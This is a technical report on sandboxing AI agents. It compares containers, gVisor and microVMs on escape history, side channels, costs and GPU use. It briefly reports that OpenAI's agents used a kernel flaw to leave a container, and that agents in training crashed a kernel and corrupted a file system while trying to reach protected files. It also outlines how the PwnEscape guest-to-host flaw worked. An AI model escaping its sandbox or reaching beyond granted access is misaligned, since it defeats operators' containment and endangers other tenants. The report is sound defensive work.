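The public demonstrations were not ready-made attacks on a cloud. Ubuntu says the program published for Januscape crashes the host, although it also mentions reports of a full exploit. The Zapscape program runs commands as root, again on an emulated machine, and Kim says that adapting it to a real cloud "is not a difficult task". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) listed no known real attacks using Januscape on 8 July, and The Hacker News reported none for Zapscape a month later.

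### PwnEscape and the Vercel challenge

When Vercel opened its $1 million challenge, it argued that isolation requires both the microVM and the host's network controls to hold. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at pwn.ai, found a flaw where the two meet, in the host kernel code that handles packets from guests.

A guest in a virtual machine has only a simulated network card. In a typical KVM system, the host's kernel takes each packet from that card and sends it on through the real one. So although the guest has its own kernel, every packet it sends becomes input for the host's kernel too.

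The fault was in a shortcut that saves computing time. Each packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that shows whether they arrived intact. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that a guest may leave the checksum for the host to calculate, and attach instructions on where to write it. The host's kernel did not check those instructions carefully enough, so a guest could make it overwrite part of the packet that the kernel had already checked. The kernel then relied on a false length and read past the end of the packet into neighbouring memory.

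Firecracker's filter couldn't prevent this, because a sandbox with a network connection must be able to send packets. gVisor's Sentry prepares its sandboxes' packets itself, so a tenant would probably have to take over the Sentry before trying anything similar.

Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the fault, CVE-2026-99999, dates back to 2008. Yibelo's team found it in three days using GPT-5.6 Sol, for less than $700 in model costs. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* adds that people directed the search and checked the results. After Vercel's award became public, a security engineer at Perplexity AI found the same flaw in under two hours, using an AI assistant and a one-word hint about where to look.

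#### What the researchers showed

On Vercel's production servers, the team read about 32 bytes of the host's memory per packet. Vercel confirmed this. The team carried out the full takeover, running code as root on the host, on its own laboratory machines. It also crashed a server there, along with the virtual machines on it.

Cybernews' early report, *Massive zero-day*, relayed a bounty notice that referred to reading and changing other tenants' data, and it placed the flaw in KVM. Later accounts support a narrower claim about Vercel's own servers, where the confirmed result is a memory leak.

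The leak is serious even without a takeover, because the host's memory can contain other tenants' data and keys. An attacker would need more than 30,000 packets to read a megabyte, which is not many for a computer to send. But the basic leak returns whatever lies next to the packet, so the attacker might have to search through a lot of useless data.

The laboratory takeover is weaker evidence of the risk to a well-run service. iTnews notes that Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which is not how operators are supposed to run it. The exploit made the Firecracker process run the attacker's code. The jailer would have left that process with few privileges and little access to the host.

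However, the jailer might not have protected the host. Cybernews reports that the team also made small, controlled changes to the host kernel's memory. That kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions, so an attacker with enough control over its memory might be able to remove them. Nobody has publicly shown this with PwnEscape.

#### AWS and the other hosts

AWS said on 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected and that their customers did not need to act. AWS gave no reason in the statement that iTnews quotes. The jailer alone would not explain this well, because reading the host's memory does not require control of the Firecracker process.

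EC2, which rents out virtual machines, moves most customers' network traffic through separate hardware cards, so their packets probably don't reach the faulty code. Lambda's case is less clear because it uses Firecracker. AWS may set up the network differently there or may have patched its servers before the announcement.

The assurance does not cover companies that rent physical servers from AWS and run Firecracker on them, as Vercel does. They have to patch the host's kernel and restart the host, and tenants cannot fix the problem from inside a guest. The kernel's network developers accepted a fix on 8 October. Debian and Amazon Linux soon had patched versions, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs at the end of the month. According to Clubic, the German hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers, while Hetzner, also German, installed a temporary filter.

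More faults of this kind may follow. Gerke reports that the developer responsible for the fix calls it an additional safeguard, and that a fuller check of the instructions that arrive with packets is still to come.

### Leaks through a shared processor

Two tenants can also share a processor, and some attacks exploit the processor itself. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its internal memory. Another program can sometimes deduce secret data by timing that memory's responses. These attacks, of which Spectre is the best-known family, can work even if the kernel, KVM and the monitor contain no ordinary bugs.

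Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave such attacks out of their comparison but cite two studies of them. In 2023, Weissman and colleagues tested several on Firecracker. One variant of the Medusa attack leaked data between Firecracker virtual machines but did not work on the same kind of server without them. They concluded that Firecracker itself adds no protection against these attacks and relies on the host's kernel and the processor maker's updates. In 2024, Dipta and colleagues used changes in the processor's speed to identify what was running in other sandboxes, including ones built on Docker, gVisor and Firecracker.

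VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a guest virtual machine read the memory of the monitor that runs it. The researchers demonstrated it against QEMU, and on one recent AMD processor it leaked about 32 bytes a second. At that speed, copying a one-megabyte spreadsheet would take almost nine hours, but copying a 32-byte encryption key would take about a second once the attacker had located it. To block the attack, Linux now clears the processor's stored branch predictions after a guest runs and before its monitor resumes. Operators can also limit the damage by keeping valuable keys out of the monitor's process.

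These leaks mainly threaten small, valuable secrets. Agache and colleagues advise operators to turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs use one processor core at the same time. A service can also reserve cores for one tenant at a time. Those measures and prompt updates are probably enough to protect the shop owner's sales figures.

A dedicated machine is easier to justify when one leaked key would do great harm and an attacker could otherwise run code on the same server for days. A company that signs software updates, or a bank that handles payment keys, would have good reason to keep other customers' code off its server. A dedicated machine also limits the harm from an ordinary virtual machine escape, because the host has no other customers. It does not protect the networks and control programs that connect it to other customers' machines, and those were the weak point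 in the Azure case.

### The record compared with that of containers

Virtual machines and gVisor have a better record than containers, even after 2026. In the two years that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, runc had four flaws that could lead to an escape. The three microVM monitors had three such flaws in total, and gVisor had none.

The difference is larger when kernel flaws are counted, because code in a container can attack the kernel directly. gVisor's developers listed 25 high-impact kernel flaws in the first seven months of 2026. The comparable flaws for virtual machines are the three in KVM and PwnEscape, and few services were exposed to all four. ITScape affects only Arm servers, and the other two KVM flaws need nested virtualization. Of the four, only PwnEscape could have affected a service that ran Firecracker on Intel or AMD processors with nested virtualization off.

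Containers also have the worse record in real attacks. OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to leave a container on a working server, and attackers reportedly used Copy Fail within a day of its disclosure. Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious attack using PwnEscape or any of the KVM flaws. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who could break out of a cloud company's virtual machines would have good reason to keep quiet.

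The counts are not strictly comparable. gVisor's list covers a broad range of dangerous kernel flaws, some of which may not allow a container escape in practice. For each of the four virtual machine flaws, however, researchers demonstrated an attack on the host. The low number for virtual machines may also reflect how few people were searching, since Kim alone reported three of the four.

Working KVM escapes may be becoming less rare. Google's bounty programme paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Cybernews, which suggests that they were still rare then. Yibelo's team later found PwnEscape for less than $700 in model costs. Kim expects more KVM flaws and advises operators to prepare a routine for patching hosts.

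gVisor arguably has the best published record of all, with no escape attributed to its own code since 2018. But it has faced fewer public tests of the kind Vercel ran, and its rules for assigning CVEs leave out attacks that break only the Sentry.

A successful escape from a virtual machine does as much damage as one from a container, since either can expose every tenant on the server. Virtual machines make such emergencies less frequent, but a service that can't patch and restart its hosts within days will still be exposed when one happens, as many were in October while they waited for their Linux distribution to release a fix.

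## What virtual machine isolation costs

A virtual machine takes longer to start than a container, uses more memory and adds another kernel to patch. These overheads are hard to quantify. According to Rashidi, researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Most overhead figures also come from different machines, and often from companies that sell one of the designs.

### Start-up time

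The best-known figures for microVMs are from 2020, when Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker booted in about 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 MiB of memory per virtual machine. The 5 MiB covers only the virtual machine monitor, not the memory the guest's kernel uses. The boot time still holds for a small, well-prepared guest. *Firecracker Sandbox*, documentation from the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox, also gives roughly 125 milliseconds for Kata with Firecracker.

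*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about Edera's own product, reports much slower starts: 0.57 seconds for Docker, 0.68 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. Edera competes with all four and so has a reason to show them as slow, but the tests probably also differ in what they count. A stripped-down guest boots much faster than one that starts a full set of services before running a program. Even by Edera's figures, a microVM adds less than two seconds to Docker's start time, and the shop owner already waits that long for the model to write the script.

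In production, other steps can take longer than booting a virtual machine. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. It uses ordinary runc containers, and creating one took a median of 2.2 seconds, or 3.7 seconds with network restrictions. The network restrictions therefore added almost as much time as Edera's figures suggest a microVM would. When clients requested 10,000 sandboxes at once, half were usable after 116 seconds and all after 308. Much of the delay in creating sandboxes came from downloading images.

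Vendors sometimes quote far larger differences. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues at Daytona, which sells sandboxes, found in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the slowest system took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. The slowest system was a full cloud virtual machine, so the figure is weak evidence about microVMs. The gap shrank to about 1.9 times when the task included downloading a software project, patching it and running its tests.

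For long sessions, a small delay at every step matters more than a slow start. Graviet and colleagues calculate that one extra second per session adds 278 hours of machine time over a million sessions. An extra 10 milliseconds per action adds 417 hours if each session has 150 actions.

#### Snapshots and warm pools

Snapshots are the main way to make microVMs start faster. Linux can start a process quickly by copying an existing one, but *Aquifer* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for a microVM, which needs its own simulated processors and devices and its own records in KVM. *AgentENV*, an open-source system that runs Firecracker sandboxes for AI training, boots or resumes them from snapshots in under 50 milliseconds.

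Virtual machine snapshots take up a lot of storage. *SnapShare* (2026) found that duplicate data filled 43.9% of the space, not counting empty memory pages. Keeping only one copy of every page would recover that space, but it would also share private data, so the paper treats this as an unsafe ideal. Operators also have to keep secrets out of snapshots and refresh each copy's random numbers.

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes that the operator starts before anyone needs them. Yan and colleagues used one to cut the median wait for a first command to 0.05 seconds. But each waiting sandbox reserves its full memory and processor share, and it can serve only requests for its own image. A warm pool therefore suits a service that starts every tenant from the same Python image much better than it would suit DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic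 Compute (DSec)* that the median microVM image there served only one sandbox per task.

### Processor, file and network speed

Pure calculation has little overhead in any of the designs, because most of the program's instructions run directly on the processor. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) describes containers as often close to full speed for such work, and the overhead of virtual machines as small or dependent on the workload. The differences are larger when a program uses files or the network, or requests new memory.

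gVisor is slowest for programs that make many system calls, since each call goes through the Sentry. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by about 20% to 40% and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model, so their users would not have noticed.

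In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles most system calls without involving the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded about 1.3 million calls to the host when they loaded the Python libraries 100 times under gVisor, but fewer than 17,000 under Firecracker. However, a virtual machine slows a program's disk and network use, because each request passes through a simulated device. The size of the slowdown depends on the drivers and the cache settings.

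Virtual machines can also perform more consistently on a busy server. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes an 80-minute test in which one sandbox repeatedly requested memory while the researchers added a competing sandbox every ten minutes, up to seven. The runc and gVisor sandboxes slowed down as they competed for the host kernel's memory system, but the Firecracker sandbox didn't because its guest already held the memory it needed.

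| Measure | runc container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in *Goldilocks Isolation* | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s (Kata), 2.4 s (Firecracker) |
| Calculation | Close to full speed | Close to full speed | Close to full speed |
| Sequential file reads | Baseline | About 20–40% slower | Depends on disk driver and caching |
| New network connection | Baseline | 2–5 ms longer | Depends on the simulated card and its driver |
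| Memory requests beside busy neighbours | Slow down | Start slower, then slow down further | Unaffected in the Firecracker test |

### Why virtual machines use more memory

Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and background services, but this is often the smallest part of the cost.

Virtual machines also don't share a page cache, so each guest keeps its own copy of the files it reads. Huang and colleagues note that the host may cache the same data again when it reads the guest's disk file. This duplication results from the same separation that stopped Copy Fail from reaching other tenants.

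The largest overhead can be memory that the guest no longer uses. The host's kernel gets memory back when a program in a container exits, but when a program in a virtual machine exits, only the guest's kernel marks the memory as free, and the host keeps it assigned to the guest. A script that needs 500 MiB for a few seconds can therefore tie up 500 MiB for the rest of the session. DeepSeek's microVMs last a median of 15.5 minutes, and at Amazon, sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model.

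The traditional remedy is ballooning, in which a driver inside the guest claims memory that the guest isn't using so the host can use it elsewhere. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) explains that this works badly for agents because the host must choose a smaller size for the guest before anyone knows which program the model will run next. If the size is too small, that program stalls or fails. *Nanvix* (2026) describes a similar problem with resizing in general. Operators must either enlarge machines early and leave memory idle, or wait for a request and make the user wait for the resize.

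Guests can instead report their free memory to the host and still use it again later. They normally report it in blocks of 2 MiB, so a little live data can keep a whole block from being reported. Huang and colleagues combined these reports with a tool that removes file data from memory when no program has read it recently. The combination reduced memory use over time by 21.2%, with little extra work for the processor.

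Tide keeps the agent's long-lived memory separate from the memory of each program it runs, so the host can reclaim that program's memory in whole blocks when the program exits. On six tasks with three coding agents, this cut memory use by 34% to 45% and slowed the agents by 1% to 5%. To get these savings, the operator has to modify the guest's kernel, the monitor and the agent software.

DeepSeek also lets its guests read image files directly from a single copy in the host's memory. Peak memory use fell by 40.2% in testing, while peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Agache and colleagues advise public clouds to avoid this kind of sharing because it helps timing attacks. DeepSeek runs its own training jobs on this system, so it has less reason to worry than a service open to strangers.

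### How many sandboxes fit on a server

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. The microVMs handle heavier work, such as security tasks and desktop software, so the four-to-one ratio is not a controlled comparison. In a one-day sample from one server, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. DeepSeek's containers also run in groups inside larger virtual machines, which protect the physical server but don't isolate containers in the same group from each other.

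A worked example shows which costs matter most. Suppose an operator has a server with 256 GiB of memory and keeps 16 GiB of it for the host. Each sandboxed program may use up to 512 MiB. The other assumptions are:

- gVisor adds 30 MiB per sandbox.
- A microVM adds 65 MiB: 5 MiB for the monitor and 60 MiB for the guest's kernel and services.
- The server costs $2 an hour, and each run lasts one minute.

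A cautious operator reserves the full 512 MiB for every program, while another might plan for an average of 140 MiB because sandboxes are idle most of the time.

| Design | Sandboxes with full reservation | Added cost per million runs | Sandboxes planned by average use | Added cost per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc container | 480 | None | 1,755 | None |
| gVisor | 453 | $4 | 1,445 | $4 |
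| MicroVM that returns unused memory | 425 | $9 | 1,198 | $9 |
| MicroVM that keeps its peak memory | 425 | $9 | 425 | $59 |

If the operator reserves each microVM's full memory allocation, the guest kernel takes up about 11% of the server's capacity. If the operator instead plans for average use, microVMs that never return memory to the host reduce capacity by about three quarters. Getting microVMs to return unused memory therefore matters more than shrinking the guest kernel. An extra two seconds of boot time would add less than $3 to the cost of a million runs.

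The higher counts leave no room for many programs to peak at once, and the processors may run out first, but memory is often the tighter limit. At 2 processors and 8 GiB per sandbox, one type of server in Amazon's training cluster had enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested.

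A 15-minute agent session would cost 15 times as much as a one-minute run, but even the worst case in the table would add less than a tenth of a cent. A small service can ignore that, but one running 3 million such sessions a day, about what a single section of DeepSeek's system handles, would pay roughly $2,700 a day extra, or about $400 if its microVMs returned their memory.

### Training runs

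Training makes the heaviest demands on sandboxes, because a model may attempt thousands of tasks at the same time. A single DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes, and a section of about 160 servers has run more than 380,000 at once.

Amazon's team created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, all with runc. The team had first tried a managed code-execution tool from AgentCore, but the tool offered only one sandbox size, did not accept custom images and had a default limit of 1,000 simultaneous sessions. On the team's own cluster, the models' code runs as root with no seccomp profile or user namespace. Yan and colleagues say they do not claim protection against a malicious tenant.

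Some researchers remove even more isolation. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) trains coding agents without containers. It separates their tasks by giving each one its own view of the file system, and needs only about 100 MB of storage per environment. *NitroBox* leaves out support for multiple tenants because that support takes time and isn't needed for training.

These choices make sense when one organization owns every task and all the data on the server. But a model in training can still do damage. Huang and colleagues report that one agent searched the file system with an ordinary command and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another corrupted a file system while trying to reach protected files. A kernel crash stops every container that shares the kernel, so weak isolation can disrupt work even without a hostile tenant.

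Training with microVMs is feasible at large scale. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the Kimi K3 model trained in 51 million microVM sandboxes running on AgentENV. According to AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained*, the agents spent up to 98% of their time waiting for the model. AgentENV can save a sandbox in as little as 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, so a waiting sandbox needs disk space but no memory.

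Compatibility problems can lead an operator to choose virtual machines before it considers their cost. Reflection AI at first used only gVisor to train its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). As its tasks became more complex, a growing number of them, including some important external benchmarks, ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs. The company moved those tasks to Kata with Cloud Hypervisor. Tencent had similar problems and fixed gVisor instead, but few operators have engineers to spare for that.

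### Where virtual machines can run

A microVM needs the processor's virtualization features. A physical server has them, but a rented virtual machine has them only if the cloud provider supports nested virtualization. InfoQ (2026) describes the three layers of nested virtualization on AWS: Amazon's hypervisor on the physical server, the customer's hypervisor in the rented machine, and the virtual machines that the customer's hypervisor runs.

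Until February 2026, AWS customers who wanted to run KVM had to rent a whole physical server. Akaike, in *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available*, notes that even the smallest of these were quite expensive compared with other machines. On 12 February, AWS added nested virtualization for three recent families of Intel machines. Classmethod's *[Update] Nested virtualization is now supported in Amazon WorkSpaces Personal* reports that support has since expanded. Azure offered nested virtualization in 2018, according to a developer quoted by InfoQ.

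The change weakens one of Tencent's reasons for choosing gVisor, at least for new projects on AWS. It doesn't help every existing cluster, because three of the four server families that Amazon's training team uses are older than the ones AWS first supported.

Nesting also makes virtual machines slower, because a guest's request to a hypervisor may have to pass through two of them. AWS still recommends physical servers for delay-sensitive work, according to a summary on daily.dev. Huang and colleagues ran their microVM tests on physical servers to avoid nesting.

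Nested virtualization exposes more of the provider's hypervisor to attack, as Januscape showed. Techstrong.it reports that recent chips separate guests from hypervisors more strongly, which makes it feasible for providers to offer nested virtualization safely. An operator can reduce the risk by disabling it inside the sandboxes. Hostile code would then probably have to take over the rented machine before it could attack the provider. By then it would have reached every other tenant on that machine, so the provider's hypervisor protects the cloud more than it protects the operator's customers.

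### Upkeep

An operator who uses containers has to patch the host's kernel and the container runtime. Using gVisor means updating that as well. Virtual machines add a monitor and at least one guest kernel, and the number of versions to track grows quickly. The three microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested each came with a different guest kernel.

Guest kernels and monitors are fairly easy to update, because the operator can start new sandboxes on the new version and let the old ones expire. But the operator also has to rebuild each snapshot after a kernel patch, because it preserves a running copy of the old kernel. DeepSeek had 4,889 microVM snapshots in use during one week.

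A fix for KVM or another part of the host's kernel normally requires restarting the server. The operator can stop sending new sandboxes to the server, wait for the existing ones to finish and then restart it. Reflection AI retires whole clusters this way. The wait is usually short, but about 1% of DeepSeek's sandboxes last more than three hours, and AgentCore allows sessions of up to eight hours. During an emergency like PwnEscape, an operator may have to stop sandboxes before they finish.

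Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that after coordinated disclosure of a flaw, the developers of the underlying software typically had a fix ready the same day. Long delays usually came from sandbox products that bundled old versions, in one case for more than a year. A hosted service handles these updates for its customers.

### GPUs

Most AI sandboxes don't need a GPU, because the model normally runs on separate servers and the sandbox only carries out the model's commands. Editing code and running ordinary tests don't require one.

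Some sandboxes need a GPU, such as those that run customers' own models on platforms like Replicate. An agent that writes GPU code has to run it on a GPU to measure its speed. Agents that use 3D software, games or some desktop programs may need one to draw the screen.

#### Giving a virtual machine its own GPU

A GPU is harder to share than an ordinary processor. Linux can switch a processor core between tenants many times a second, and virtualization hardware keeps their memory separate, but GPUs are less well equipped for this. Alex Zenla of Edera told LinuxInsider that GPU security is a decade behind processor virtualization. Edera sells a product for this problem, so the estimate may be exaggerated.

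The usual method is passthrough, which gives one virtual machine direct access to a physical GPU at close to full speed. A GPU can read and write the computer's memory by itself, so a hardware component called the IOMMU has to confine it to that guest's memory. The guest runs the GPU's driver in its own kernel, so a bug in the driver exposes that guest instead of the host. This is a major benefit because many drivers are large, closed-source programs with full kernel privileges.

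GPU passthrough is expensive because each virtual machine takes a whole GPU, even while its agent waits for the model. It also makes the remedies for memory use and slow start-up less effective. The host normally has to keep all the guest's memory in physical RAM in case the GPU uses it, and an ordinary snapshot doesn't include the GPU's own memory.

QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor both support GPU passthrough, and Kata can use either. Firecracker simulates only a few devices, and GPUs are not among them, so adding one takes extra engineering. Daily Dose of DS reports that GPU access inside the sandbox was one of three requirements that led the Kimi team to build AgentENV on Firecracker.

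#### Sharing one GPU

With gVisor, several sandboxes can share one GPU without passthrough or virtualization hardware. This is cheaper, but, as with containers, all tenants depend on the driver in the host's kernel and on the NVIDIA toolkit.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some of its GPUs into isolated parts. DeepSeek uses it to measure the speed of several GPU programs at once, each on its own part. When exact timing doesn't matter, DeepSeek can also run several programs on one part to save hardware.

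Partitioning stops tenants from competing for the same part of the GPU, but tenants in containers on one kernel still share the driver. Hostile tenants would still need separate virtual machines, each with its own partition, and the virtual machine monitor and NVIDIA's software would have to support this. Because partitions are fixed, some of the GPU can also sit idle when a tenant needs less than a full partition.

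DeepSeek gives full virtual machines a simulated GPU and renders their graphics on the host. This lets many guests share one card, but software on the host has to process their drawing requests, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws.

Operators can reduce the expense by using GPUs only for the steps that need them. DeepSeek compiles GPU programs in ordinary sandboxes and sends only the finished programs to a sandbox with a GPU. A service that runs strangers' code could do the same and give each tenant a whole GPU for a few seconds at a time, as long as it cleared the GPU's memory between tenants.
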